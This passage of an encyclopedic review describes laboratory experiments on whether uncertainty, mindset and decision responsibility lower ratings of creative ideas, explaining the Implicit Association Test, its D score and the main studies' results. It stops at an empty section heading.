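# Laboratory experiments on bias against creative ideas under uncertainty

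## What the experiments measure: creativity, uncertainty and implicit attitudes

The bias against creativity is a proposed tendency to think less of an idea because it is new, even among people who say they want new ideas. Psychologists and management researchers study it mostly in short laboratory experiments in which students or managers judge someone else's idea.

In 1995 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published a chapter titled "Why No One Really Wants Creativity", which Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) credit with inspiring *The Bias Against Creativity*, the best-known of the experimental papers. Staw thinks that admiration for creative people comes late. "The thing we celebrate is the after-effect," he said in Publetariat's *Inside The Box*, a repost of a Slate article. Starbuck (1995), in *How Organizations Channel Creativity*, a chapter of the same book as Staw's, argued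 that hiring creative people is not enough, since all organisations ignore or suppress some forms of creativity. Mueller and colleagues cite studies showing a similar mismatch in schools, where teachers called creativity an important goal but disliked the pupils who showed it.

However, rejection alone is weak evidence that people dislike creative ideas. A firm that receives a hundred new ideas and can pay for only three will reject ninety-seven, whatever its managers feel about creativity. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can hold the idea constant and change only the state of mind of the person judging it.

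### Novel, useful and good

A creative idea is usually defined as one that is both novel and useful. For example, there are several ways to try to keep a parked bicycle's saddle dry. A well-stitched waterproof cover works well but is familiar, so it has quality without novelty. Buttering the saddle every evening is novel but not useful, because the butter ruins the rider's trousers. A saddle that flips over on a hinge when the rider gets off, leaving a dry side for the morning, is novel and probably useful, which makes it creative. Creative ideas can still vary in quality, meaning how well they do their job overall. The hinged saddle could be worse than the cover if its hinge works loose.

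A novelty penalty is a lower rating for a more novel idea than for a less novel idea of equal quality. Suppose the hinged saddle and the cover keep riders equally dry, cost the same and last as long. If judges still rate the hinged saddle lower, they are penalising it for being new. Testing for this is difficult because researchers must establish that the ideas are equally good without relying on the judgements that may be biased. An experiment that shows people a single idea can find only that one group of judges rates it lower than another group does, which is not a novelty penalty in this strict sense.

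An idea's novelty and usefulness can vary separately. In *Instructing children to construct ideas into products alters children's creative idea selection*, seven teachers and creativity researchers scored children's suggestions for improving a toy elephant separately for originality and feasibility. The 20 suggestions used in the experiment covered all four combinations of high and low originality and feasibility.

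Researchers combine novelty and usefulness into a creativity score in very different ways. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), five trained judges score each quality on a 10-point scale, and creativity is the product of the two. An idea that scores 8 for novelty and 3 for usefulness gets 24, one point less than an idea that scores 5 on both. Mueller and colleagues instead had participants rate an idea on six synonyms for "creative", including "novel", "creative", "inventive" and "original". These four words have little to do with usefulness, so the first idea would probably score higher than the second on this scale. A low creativity rating can therefore mean that an idea is not very new in one study, but that it is new and useless in another.

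A researcher interviewed in Contagious' *We already knew there’s a bias against creativity* found that people disagree more about an idea's usefulness as its novelty increases. This complicates the field's standard method, the consensual assessment technique, which relies on agreement among independent judges.

### Four outcomes that are easy to run together

The studies report at least four different things:

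1. *An attitude to creativity in general.* Participants say how positive or negative they find words such as "inventive", or take a timed test from which the researcher infers the answer. They need not see any idea at all.
2. *A creativity rating of one idea.* Participants score a new kind of running shoe, say, from 1 to 7 for how creative it is.
3. *A choice among ideas.* de Buisonjé, Ritter and colleagues, for instance, had participants pick the five most creative ideas from a pool of 18.
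4. *The accuracy of a forecast.* Participants predict how well a new idea will do with its audience or market, which researchers call creative forecasting, and the researcher compares the prediction with what happened.

A result on one of these measures does not establish a result on another. Suppose uncertainty makes a judge rate every idea half a point lower. The order of the ideas stays the same, so the judge still chooses the same ones. The accuracy of the judge's forecasts is also unchanged if the researcher measures it by correlating them with later sales. Choices shift only if uncertainty lowers the ratings of novel ideas more than those of ordinary ones, and an experimenter needs to include both kinds to detect that.

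A high rating doesn't guarantee adoption either. Someone can call the hinged saddle the most creative idea and still buy the cover. The model in *Subjective valuation as a domain-general process in creative thinking* allows for this because it separates noticing how original and adequate an idea is, valuing it according to one's own preferences, and selecting the idea with the highest value. In choice tasks, picking the "most creative" ideas tests whether people recognise creativity, whereas picking the ideas to fund would test whether they want it.

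Forecasts of an idea's success are hard to check when a firm drops the idea, because it never reaches the market and nobody learns whether dropping it was right. Researchers can fully score forecasts only when the ideas went ahead regardless of the judge's opinion.

*A systematic review of creativity evaluation and creativity selection measurement tasks* (2026) similarly distinguishes evaluation, which assesses options against standards such as originality and usefulness, from selection, a yes-or-no decision to take an idea further. It found "many scattered tasks" for both and no agreement on how to measure performance in either. Two experiments whose results seem to conflict may therefore have measured different things.

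People citing this work can easily confuse one outcome with another. Participants in the study by Mueller and colleagues sorted words, answered questionnaires and, in the second of two experiments, scored one running shoe, but they did not screen ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a framework for how firms develop new products, nevertheless cites the study to support the claim that people's implicit associations count against original ideas when firms screen them.

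### Three things called uncertainty

Uncertainty is not knowing how something will turn out. The experiments vary it in ways that have rather little in common.

One way to study uncertainty is to make participants feel uncertain. Mueller and colleagues told some participants that they might receive extra money through a random lottery unrelated to any idea. Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, frightened some participants with a scene from the film *Paranormal Activity 3*, on the theory that fear involves a sense of uncertainty. They did not directly measure whether the viewers felt uncertain.

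Researchers can also change how well people tolerate uncertainty. In their second experiment, Mueller and colleagues had half the participants write an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half write one arguing that every problem has more than one. The first essay should make people impatient for a single right answer.

People can also doubt whether the idea itself will work, is practical or can be reproduced reliably. Novel ideas raise more of this doubt than familiar ones. Evaluators in firms mostly face this kind of doubt, because they have to judge an idea before the product exists.

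A person waiting for a lottery result can be sure that a hinged saddle is silly. Testing the hinge would reduce doubt about the saddle, but not about the lottery. The experiments do not always distinguish these meanings of uncertainty. Mueller and colleagues used essays that were supposed to change participants' tolerance for uncertainty, but checked whether they had worked by asking how uncertain participants felt about an idea, which measures doubt.

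### The Implicit Association Test

If people feel bound to praise creativity, asking them about it may not reveal much. Mueller and colleagues therefore also measured implicit attitudes, which are likes or dislikes that researchers infer from how quickly people respond rather than from what they say. They used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998.

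Words appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts each one as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. Lee and colleagues use four categories: creativity ("novel", "unique"), practicality ("useful", "feasible"), good ("joy", "lovely") and bad ("agony", "nasty"). In the blocks that count towards the score, two categories share each key.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key | Use |
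|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | practicality | creativity | practice |
| 2 | 20 | good | bad | practice |
| 3 | 20 | practicality, good | creativity, bad | scored |
| 4 | 40 | practicality, good | creativity, bad | scored |
| 5 | 20 | creativity | practicality | practice |
| 6 | 20 | creativity, good | practicality, bad | scored |
| 7 | 40 | creativity, good | practicality, bad | scored |

The test is based on the assumption that sharing a key is easier when the participant already associates the two categories. Someone who links creativity with bad things should respond faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. After a wrong answer, a red cross appears and the participant has to correct the answer, which takes extra time. Half the participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because the pairing that comes first tends to look stronger.

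The usual summary is the D score. With M for the mean response time in a block and SD for the standard deviation of all the trials in two blocks taken together, it is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_6 - M_3}{SD_{3,6}} + \frac{M_7 - M_4}{SD_{4,7}}\right)$$

Suppose a participant averages 780 milliseconds in block 3 and 840 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300 across both. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 60/300, or 0.20. In the longer blocks, the averages are 720 and 750 and the standard deviation is again 300, so the ratio is 30/300, or 0.10. The mean of the two ratios is a D of 0.15. The score is positive because the participant was slower, by about 45 milliseconds per key press, when creativity shared a key with good. Researchers read a positive score as a bias against creativity. Mueller and colleagues reported the same average, 0.15, for participants in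 their lottery condition.

The division matters because responding slowly is enough to produce a larger gap. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared scoring rules on data from thousands of visitors to a Yale website. In a test comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore, among strong supporters of either man, the slowest group had a raw gap about six times that of the fastest group. With D, the ratio fell to about 1.4.

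The D score on the creativity test measures attitudes toward creativity relative to practicality. A positive score could come from someone who dislikes creativity, or equally from someone who likes creativity but likes practicality a little more. A score of zero means no preference between the two, even if the person loves both. The test also counts "useful" as a practicality word, although usefulness is half of the definition of a creative idea. The test is therefore closer to a comparison of novelty with usefulness.

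The word "implicit" also suggests more than the test shows. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend using the word to mean "indirectly measured", not "unconscious". They put the average correlation between two sittings of the same test at 0.50, which is high enough to compare group averages but too low to diagnose one person from one sitting. Critics dispute how much the response times reveal about attitudes.

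Researchers use mediation analysis to connect these scores with creativity ratings. They estimate how much the treatment (here, uncertainty) shifts the IAT score, and how much the rating changes with the IAT score when the treatment is held fixed. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect. Researchers randomly assign only the treatment, so the link between IAT scores and ratings is still a correlation, and something else that affects both could produce it.

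Researchers have offered three explanations for low ratings of creative ideas. The first is that uncertainty brings out an aversion to creativity that people do not acknowledge. The second is that the ratings result from the evaluator's mindset and role, such as thinking about how to carry an idea out or having to answer for the result. The third is that ordinary judgement can explain the ratings, because an evaluator who has nothing against novelty may still have good reason to mark down an idea about which less is known.

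## First view: uncertainty brings out an unacknowledged aversion to creative ideas

Mueller and colleagues proposed that people reject the creative ideas they say they want because of an unacknowledged aversion to them. They circulated their paper from 2010 and published it in *Psychological Science* in January 2012.

### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Novelty brings doubt about whether an idea will work. Every creative idea is novel, so every creative idea raises some doubt of this kind.
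2. People find uncertainty unpleasant and try to get rid of it. Backing a novel idea can also end in failure or ridicule. People therefore have negative associations with novelty as well as positive ones.
3. When people feel uncertain, the negative associations come to mind more easily.
4. There is strong social pressure to support creativity, so few people will admit to disliking it.
5. The dislike therefore shows up in implicit measures rather than in what people say, and it leads them to give creative ideas lower ratings.

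Mueller and colleagues took this pattern from research on racial bias, in which people who sincerely believe in equality can still have negative associations with a racial group. Similarly, a manager may sincerely want new ideas and still associate novelty with failed projects. On this view, the manager has both attitudes, and uncertainty brings out the negative one.

The third step is the boldest because it doesn't require the uncertainty to come from the idea itself. It predicts that someone waiting to hear about an unrelated payment will think worse of a hinged bicycle saddle. *A Bias Against Creativity?*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a lottery as simulating the discomfort that novel ideas cause. A lottery can do this only if uncertainty about a payment affects people in the same way as uncertainty about an idea.

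Mueller described the doubt slightly differently in a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Is There A Hidden Bias Against Creativity?* If you ask people whether they can come up with a creative solution to a problem, Mueller said, "you're not going to know". This is doubt about producing an idea, while the paper's argument is about people judging an existing idea and doubting whether it will work.

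Steps 1, 2 and 4 rest on earlier research. Step 2 has exceptions, since people buy lottery tickets and read detective novels. The two experiments in the paper test steps 3 and 5.

### A lottery for extra pay

The first experiment had 73 participants, with an average age of about 23. Mueller and colleagues told 28 of them, chosen at random, that they could win extra money in the lottery, and gave the other 45 no such chance. In a separate pilot study with 82 people, the lottery had made participants feel more uncertain.

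All 73 participants took the IAT, in which the good words included "cake" and "sunshine" and the bad ones "vomit" and "poison". They also rated words related to creativity and practicality from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). They did not judge any ideas, so this experiment tests step 3 but not the lower ratings in step 5.

The lottery group's average IAT score was 0.15, a preference for practicality, and the other group's was −0.23, a preference for creativity. If response times have a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, the gap of 0.38 is about 114 milliseconds per key press.

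To compare this gap with results on other scales, we can divide it by the standard deviation of scores within the groups, which gives the standardised effect size *d*:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{uncertain}} - M_{\text{comparison}}}{SD_{\text{within groups}}} = \frac{0.15 - (-0.23)}{0.50} \approx 0.76$$

By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.76 means about 78% of the lottery group scored above the other group's average. But with only 73 people the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 1.25.

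Stated attitudes hardly differed between the groups (*d* of about 0.14, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Participants said they liked creativity and practicality about equally, rating the creativity words 5.37 on average and the practicality words 5.43. The accepted manuscript gives average stated biases of 0.02 for the lottery group and −0.11 for the others. The signs are probably reversed, because these figures are inconsistent with the manuscript's overall average of 0.06, but reversing them doesn't change the conclusion.

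Mueller and colleagues also measured openness to experience, a personality trait associated with creativity. More open people had less implicit bias, but the lottery still affected bias after the researchers adjusted for openness.

### One correct answer or several

In the second experiment, 140 undergraduates took the same tests after writing an essay. Half argued that problems have one correct solution, and the other half argued that they have several. The researchers reasoned that creative problem solving involves producing many options and then narrowing them down to the best one, and that the narrowing makes people want to eliminate uncertainty.

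The students then rated a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, which cooled the foot and reduced blisters. The researchers had chosen an idea that did not obviously trade novelty against usefulness. In a pretest, 36 other undergraduates scored the shoe at 5.62 out of 7 for novelty, 5.85 for practicality and 5.82 for creativity.

Students who had argued for one solution averaged 0.07 on the IAT, against −0.16 for those who had argued for several (*d* ≈ 0.52). The one-solution group also rated the shoe less creative, at 5.06 against 5.76 (*d* ≈ 0.70). Stated attitudes were again almost identical, with a bias of 0.20 in one group and 0.22 in the other.

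Every student wrote one of the two essays, so the gap could mean that the first essay lowered ratings or that the second, which argued for several solutions, raised them. The pretest suggests that the first essay lowered them, because students who wrote no essay rated the shoe 5.82, close to the 5.76 from students who wrote the second. This is weak evidence, because the pretest used different people and a simpler question.

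The results for individual students fit step 5 less well. Students with a higher implicit bias did tend to rate the shoe lower (a correlation of −0.33), and the researchers concluded that the bias explained part of the essays' effect. But the uncertainty students reported feeling about an idea was almost unrelated to their rating of the shoe (−0.01).

Earlier research had found that uncertainty prompts people to look for creative ideas, but Mueller and colleagues' experiments suggested that it also makes people worse at recognising them, which they called a "deep irony". They also suggested that a firm or journal may create the aversion by asking its gatekeepers to find the single best idea.

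### Fear and anger

Uncertainty is often unpleasant, and a bad mood alone might make people rate ideas more harshly. Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a bad mood by comparing fear with anger.

The researchers relied on the appraisal model of emotion, in which each emotion comes with a typical interpretation of the situation. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but frightened people don't know what will happen next, while angry people usually feel sure about what happened and who is to blame. If unpleasantness lowers ratings, angry people should rate ideas about as low as frightened people do. If uncertainty lowers them, angry people's ratings should be closer to those of happy people, who also feel fairly certain.

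The participants were 192 students from psychology classes at a South Korean university. The researchers told them that the experiment was about attention and creativity, and showed each of them one of three clips: the scene from *Paranormal Activity 3* in which a mysterious force torments a girl, a news report about child abuse at a daycare centre, or a cheerful wedding scene from *About Time*. The students then took the IAT, reported their attitudes and rated the creativity of two ideas: self-driving vehicles that communicate with one another to prevent accidents, and roads that generate electricity when people walk on them.

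| Emotion | Unpleasant | Uncertain | Implicit bias (IAT) | Stated bias | Creativity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear (65 people) | yes | yes | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.34 |
| Anger (66) | yes | no | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Happiness (61) | no | no | −0.20 | −0.01 | 0.19 |

The ratings in the last column combine both ideas and are standardized across all participants (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Compared with anger, fear raised implicit bias by a *d* of about 0.57 and lowered ratings by about 0.47. Anger and happiness did not differ significantly on either measure, and the three groups did not differ in their stated attitudes. We would expect these results if uncertainty mattered and unpleasantness did not.

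The clips did not produce pure emotions. In a pretest with seven viewers per clip, the news report caused more fear than the wedding scene. If anything, this would make the difference between fear and anger harder to detect. A more serious problem is that fear and anger also differ in other ways. For example, frightened people tend to feel less in control than angry people, and feeling helpless might also lower ratings.

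The design would be more complete with a pleasant but uncertain emotion. Lee and colleagues considered hope but left it out because they thought film clips could not produce it reliably. The lottery in the first experiment by Mueller and colleagues may have produced a similar state, since a chance of extra money is uncertain but hardly frightening. It also raised implicit bias, which suggests that uncertainty can have this effect without much unpleasantness. That would support the role of uncertainty but fit less well with step 2, which attributes the dislike of novelty to the unpleasantness of not knowing. However, nobody measured how pleasant participants found the lottery.

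Lee and colleagues also had no neutral clip, but Mastria, Agnoli and Corazza (2019) included a neutral condition in *How does emotion influence the creativity evaluation of exogenous alternative ideas?* They had 55 students in Bologna rate 252 uses for everyday objects on a five-point scale. The uses were ordinary (a bicycle as transport), moderately creative (as a slide) or highly creative (as a chandelier). Before rating each use, the students saw a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photograph. The unpleasant photographs included violence and mutilated bodies.

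Averaged over all the uses, ratings after unpleasant photographs did not differ significantly from ratings after neutral ones. This supports the conclusion that a bad mood alone does not make people rate ideas lower. But unpleasant photographs lowered ratings of the moderately creative uses by 0.23 of a point and had no clear effect on ratings of the highly creative ones. Photographs of violence probably frighten people as well as upset them, so on the aversion view, ratings of the most novel ideas should have fallen most. Mastria and colleagues suggest that people are least sure whether moderately creative uses are appropriate. That could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

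### Dislike, or a weaker preference?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that uncertain people associated words such as "vomit", "poison" and "agony" more with creativity than with practicality, but their figures better support a weaker claim.

The three groups that the researchers had made uncertain averaged 0.15, 0.07 and 0.08 on the IAT. Each average is about one and a half standard errors above zero, so any one of them could be due to chance. Pooling the three gives an average of about 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.15. The groups probably did prefer practicality, but only slightly. With a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, the difference is about 25 milliseconds per key press.

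The comparison groups preferred creativity more clearly, with averages of −0.23, −0.16, −0.15 and −0.20, each about three standard errors below zero. The best-supported finding is therefore that a preference for creativity disappears when people are uncertain, and "aversion" is a strong word for that.

### What the view adds to a preference for the familiar

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and to treat something's existence as a sign that it is good. Either tendency would count against new ideas, so we might ask whether a hidden aversion is also needed to explain the bias.

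The aversion view differs from a simple preference for the familiar in three ways. Such a preference should be constant, but Mueller and colleagues found that people who were not uncertain preferred creativity. The aversion view also implies that people are both drawn to creativity and averse to it. In the groups made uncertain, 95% of participants still rated creativity above the neutral point when asked. Finally, a preference for the familiar mainly affects what people like or choose, but on the aversion view, an uncertain person is also less likely to recognize the hinged saddle as creative.

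The first difference is the best supported, but it rules out only a constant preference for the familiar. People may prefer the familiar more strongly when they feel uncertain, which would produce the same IAT scores because the test only compares creativity with practicality. A test that measured attitudes to creativity on their own would help distinguish this preference from an aversion to creative ideas.

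Later experiments used another implicit measure, in which researchers record the path of participants' hand or mouse as they choose between two options in the upper corners of a screen. If the path to one option bends towards the other, the researchers infer that the rejected option attracted the participant. Reis, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used this method in two experiments with 51 adults each, reported in *Sticky tradition impedes selection of creative ideas*. They found a strong pull towards traditional uses of objects over creative ones.

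These participants leaned towards tradition even though the researchers had not set out to make them uncertain, whereas the comparison groups on the IAT leaned towards creativity. One possible reason is that the IAT uses words like "inventive", which sound attractive in general, while an actual creative use for an object raises the question of whether it would work. That explanation would fit step 1, but the result would also fit a plain preference for familiar uses, or the fact that a familiar use is quicker to understand.

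Reis and Kunde (2024), in *How to overcome biases against creativity*, tested whether familiarity with a creative use and confidence in it could counteract the pull towards tradition. Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The innovation bias*, report that the pull was much weaker when the ideas were participants' own. They suggest that people are more confident that their own ideas will work, which would reduce the uncertainty. But people also know their own ideas better, so this result does not show whether less doubt or greater familiarity weakened the pull.

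*The innovation bias* reports four preregistered online experiments in which Reis and colleagues had participants choose between a current product and either an older or a newer one, such as a car and a carriage, or a car and a self-driving car. They recruited 272 adults and analysed 226 after exclusions. When participants picked the car over the self-driving car, their movements bent more towards the rejected option than when they made the opposite choice. This pull towards the innovation was substantial in all four experiments, between 0.74 and 1.02 standard deviations of the within-person difference. Participants also felt a somewhat smaller pull towards the carriage when the alternative was the car.

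If people generally preferred the familiar, they should have been drawn to the car both times. Reis and colleagues argue that people were drawn to the innovations because a product that already exists has been shown, to some extent, to work. On this account, people are wary of untested ideas but can find novelty attractive when there is little doubt about whether it works. That supports the first step of the aversion view, but suggests the aversion is to doubt rather than novelty. However, the experiments did not vary or measure doubt, and the carriage and the self-driving car may have been more interesting to look at than an ordinary car.

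### From disliking an idea to failing to recognise it

The aversion view also requires that people's attitude to creativity in general affects how creative they rate a particular idea. Mueller and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as a failure to recognise a creative idea, so in their account a dislike of creativity must affect how people perceive the idea.

Goncalo later co-authored *Implicit impressions of creative people* (Katz, Mann and colleagues, 2022), which measured whether participants given a short story about someone's creativity had formed an implicit impression of that person as creative. The study used the affect misattribution procedure instead of the IAT. In the usual version, a participant briefly sees a picture and then judges an unfamiliar symbol, and the reaction to the picture influences the judgement of the symbol.

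Across four studies, Katz and colleagues found that people do form such impressions of a person's creativity, and that these are distinct from generally positive feelings about the person. The impressions also helped to predict how participants intended to behave towards the person, even after the researchers accounted for stated judgements. If seeing someone as creative is distinct from liking them, the same could be true of ideas, and people might dislike an idea while still recognising that it is creative. This does not refute the aversion view, because liking and recognition could still influence each other, but it does mean that a low IAT preference for creativity cannot be treated as a failure to recognise it.

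In the last of the four studies, participants judged an inventor whose new technology improved either a running shoe or a sex toy. Gies College of Business' *New research explores implicit biases of creativity* (2022) reports that participants said the sex toy inventor was less creative, but their implicit impressions of the two inventors did not differ. In the 2012 experiments, by contrast, uncertainty changed implicit attitudes but not stated ones.

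The two results are compatible if social pressure distorts what people say. People may overstate how much they like creativity in general because praising it is respectable, and understate how creative they find the inventor of a sex toy because praising that inventor is embarrassing. The 2022 study therefore supports step 4, that what people say about creativity depends partly on what is acceptable to say. But it also gives a reason for low creativity ratings that involves no hidden aversion, since participants openly rated the inventor as less creative while their implicit impression was just as favourable.

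## Second view: the evaluator's mindset and responsibility lower the rating

On the second view, a creativity rating depends on what the evaluator is thinking about and is responsible for. Someone who asks what the hinged saddle is for will think of dry trousers, while someone who asks how to build it will think of rust and loose screws. Someone who will be blamed if it fails may want to know whether anyone else likes it. The same person could therefore rate the same saddle as more or less creative on different days, without any hidden dislike of novelty.

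Jennifer Mueller, who led the work on hidden aversion, also led the two main papers behind this view. One is about how abstractly evaluators think, and the other is about their responsibility for the decision.

### Thinking about why and thinking about how

Construal level is how abstractly a person thinks. Abstract thinking is about why someone does something, and concrete thinking is about how. *The Role of Abstraction* (2025), a study of how teenagers choose among ideas, gives the example of two children throwing a ball in a yard. A person thinking abstractly (at a high construal level) might say that the children are having fun, while a person thinking concretely (at a low level) might say that two boys are tossing and catching a red ball. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about distant things than about near ones.

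In *Construing creativity*, Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan (2014) applied this theory to how people judge ideas. People judge an idea's creativity mostly from their knowledge of the field, but nobody knows for certain whether a new idea will work. The researchers argue that people therefore also rely on other cues, such as whether the idea fits their current way of thinking. Earlier studies had found that unfamiliar things prompt abstract thinking, so a novel idea should fit an abstract mindset better than a concrete one. Thinking about "how" also draws attention to practical and social obstacles, which may make people doubt the idea.

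In their first experiment, 168 people on an online work platform rated the running shoe from the 2012 experiments. The researchers told some that the idea came from someone far away and others that it came from someone nearby. They dropped 55 people who later failed a question about where the idea had come from. The remaining 113 rated the shoe 6.14 out of 7 on average if they were told it came from far away and 5.82 if they were told it came from nearby (*d* = 0.37). Dropping a third of the participants could have distorted the comparison, but the gap was the same 0.32 points when the researchers included everyone.

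Distance could instead have raised the rating by making the idea seem more exotic. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore tried to change how people were thinking without mentioning distance. They asked 82 people at an American university to write about backing up a computer, driving a car and getting dressed. Half wrote about why people do these things and half about how. All of them then rated four ideas for improving student life. A separate group of 46 people had judged two of these ideas more creative than the other two.

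| Idea | Rating in the pilot | After "why" | After "how" | "Why" minus "how" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course recommendations, like Netflix's for films | 5.07 | 5.57 | 5.00 | 0.57 |
| A day to work on anything, then present it to a professor | 4.82 | 4.86 | 4.17 | 0.69 |
| Lunches with computer help-desk staff | 3.78 | 4.26 | 4.28 | −0.02 |
| Only vegan food on campus | 3.20 | 2.98 | 3.22 | −0.24 |

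The two creative ideas got clearly lower ratings after "how", while the differences for the other two could easily be due to chance. This is stronger evidence than a lower rating for a single shoe, because it means "how" thinking did not just make people harsher about everything. "How" thinking could also affect which ideas people choose. After "why", the free working day ranked second, well ahead of the help-desk lunches. After "how", it fell just behind them, although that small gap could be due to chance.

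This still doesn't strictly show a novelty penalty, because nobody established that the four ideas were equally good. The result is also consistent with only half of the argument about fit. If people prefer ideas that match their way of thinking, "how" thinking should have made the ordinary ideas look more creative, but it did not do so reliably. The researchers suggest that people use fit as a cue only when an idea might be creative.

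### "How" lowered ratings, but "why" did not raise them

The first two experiments had no neutral group, so they could not show whether "why" thinking raised ratings or "how" thinking lowered them. In the third, 73 students rated only the course recommendations. Before rating them, some students wrote about "why", others wrote about "how", and a control group wrote nothing. The students also reported how much they doubted the idea.

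| Writing task | Creativity rating | Doubt about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.72 | 3.54 |
| "Why" | 5.37 | 3.42 |
| "How" | 4.80 | 4.62 |

"How" thinking lowered the creativity rating by 0.92 points compared with the control group. "Why" thinking did not raise it, and the average was slightly but not significantly lower than in the control group. So asking evaluators to think about "why" may help if they would otherwise think about "how", but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to help other evaluators.

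Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan suggest that merely reading a novel idea may make people think abstractly, in which case the control group would already have been in a "why" mindset. They call this speculation because they did not measure how abstractly participants were thinking.

Doubt seems to explain much of the result in this experiment. Among the 49 students who did a writing task, the standardised effect of the task on ratings fell from 0.31 to 0.11 when the researchers adjusted for doubt. In the first experiment, however, people who heard that the shoe came from nearby felt only slightly more doubt, and doubt was only weakly related to their ratings (a correlation of −0.15). There was also almost no link in the 2012 experiment with essays. The researchers think doubt matters more when the task itself makes people think about "how". This explanation is plausible but rests on one small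 experiment.

*The Role of Abstraction* tested choices instead of ratings. In its second study, 129 Chinese teenagers aged 16 to 18 wrote about either why or how to stay in a good mood. They then saw every possible pair from a set of ten uses for a paper cup and picked the more creative use in each. They did the same with ten ways to deal with emotional distress. Trained raters had already scored all the ideas.

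The "why" group chose ideas with higher creativity scores, as expected. Their choices were no more novel than the "how" group's, but they were more practical, which is unexpected if "how" thinking makes people worry about practicality. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that abstract thinking promotes novelty in teenagers' choices. The researchers also lost the data they needed to check whether the writing task had worked. The study therefore supports the claim that "why" thinking helps people choose creative ideas, but not that it does so by making them more open to novelty.

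### Seeking gains and avoiding losses

Evaluators' goals might also affect how much novelty they see. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Is It New?*, studied regulatory focus, meaning whether someone is mainly pursuing gains (a promotion focus) or avoiding harm (a prevention focus). They argue that people associate novelty with both adventure and danger, and that pursuing gains brings the pleasant associations to mind, which leads people to see more novelty in a new idea.

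In their first study, 90 students helped a mouse out of a maze on paper. Half of the students had a maze with a piece of cheese outside it, and the other half had one with an owl hovering above. The students then rated the novelty of drawings of aliens and pictures made from circles. For each extra point of novelty that an alien had scored in a pilot study, ratings rose by 1.34 points in the cheese group and 1.13 in the owl group. The result for the circle pictures was similar (1.06 and 0.86).

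The difference is small, but it helps separate the explanations. A drawing of an alien has no practical function, so evaluators need not wonder whether it will work. If the result is right, an evaluator's state of mind can change how novel something looks even without practical doubt, which the accounts based on doubt do not predict.

Zhou and colleagues had 51 employees of a large technology company rate ten suggestions from their own workplace. Five experts at the company had already scored the suggestions. Employees with a strong promotion focus were better than others at distinguishing the more novel suggestions from the less novel ones, and those with a strong prevention focus were worse. In a third study, 44 human-resources managers rated old and new practices in their field. Managers saw a larger difference in novelty between the two if their company's website mentioned innovation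 or creativity in its culture statement (1.34 points versus 0.67). The researchers did not assign participants to a mindset or a company in either study, so other differences between the people could explain the results.

The last study combined the maze with a stated purpose for the ideas. The researchers told 118 students that suggestions about teaching were meant either to improve its quality or to stop it from declining. Students who had helped the mouse escape the owl saw less of a difference in novelty when the aim was to prevent a decline. The researchers had also predicted that the improvement aim would help the cheese group, but it did not.

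Zhou and colleagues conclude that these factors affect judgements of novelty and creativity but have little effect on judgements of usefulness. However, usefulness may well have been affected too. Among the employees, the estimated effect of promotion focus was 0.23 for novelty and 0.20 for usefulness. Only the first was statistically significant, mainly because the estimate for usefulness was less precise.

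### Having the final say

In 2018, Mueller, Melwani, Loewenstein and Deal proposed that responsibility for a decision changes what people see as creative. People who have to allocate money tend to adopt an *economic mindset*, in which they prioritize accuracy, rationality and self-interest. New ideas have no track record, so people in this mindset look for other evidence, such as *social approval cues*. These are signs that other people like the idea, such as crowdfunding pledges. If the signs are poor, the decision-maker sees the idea as less creative.

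*Not seeing the good ideas?*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where Melwani worked, describes two studies. In the first, 154 students watched a video about making roofing from recycled nappies. Some believed they had the final say on whether the idea would get money from a campus contest. The others believed the organisers would combine their opinions with those of other students. The researchers also told some students that the idea had raised only 22% of its goal on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and others that it had passed its goal and attracted thousands of likes on Facebook.

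Students with the final say were more likely to be in an economic mindset, and more likely to give the idea a low rating when it had little support. The researchers measured the mindset only after the students had decided, so making the decision could have influenced their answers.

In the second study, 84 managers and executives at a multibillion-dollar corporation rated the creativity of a "password pill". Once swallowed, the pill uses stomach acid to power a tiny chip that sends a signal to phones and computers, so the person's body becomes the password. The researchers told each participant, at random, that the pill had raised either 22% or 94% of its Kickstarter goal. Participants who had spent more time in decision-making roles were more likely to have an economic mindset. These experienced decision-makers lowered their ratings by about 1.5 points on a 7-point scale when support was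 weak, but not when it was strong.

This drop is larger than the ones after "how" thinking, and it came from working managers. But the managers were not asked to decide anything, so the researchers have to assume that years of making decisions gave the managers a lasting habit of mind. The random assignment shows that weak support lowered ratings, but not that decision-making experience made managers more sensitive to it, because people who have made decisions for longer may also be older or have seen more products fail.

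The managers seem to have used the pill's popularity, the kind of cue Melwani calls "fool's gold", to judge how creative it was. In both studies, usefulness ratings were unrelated to the person's role, mindset or information about support. Weak support could be a sensible reason to doubt an idea, because it suggests that few people want it, but we would then expect it to lower usefulness ratings.

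### Does responsibility always count against novelty?

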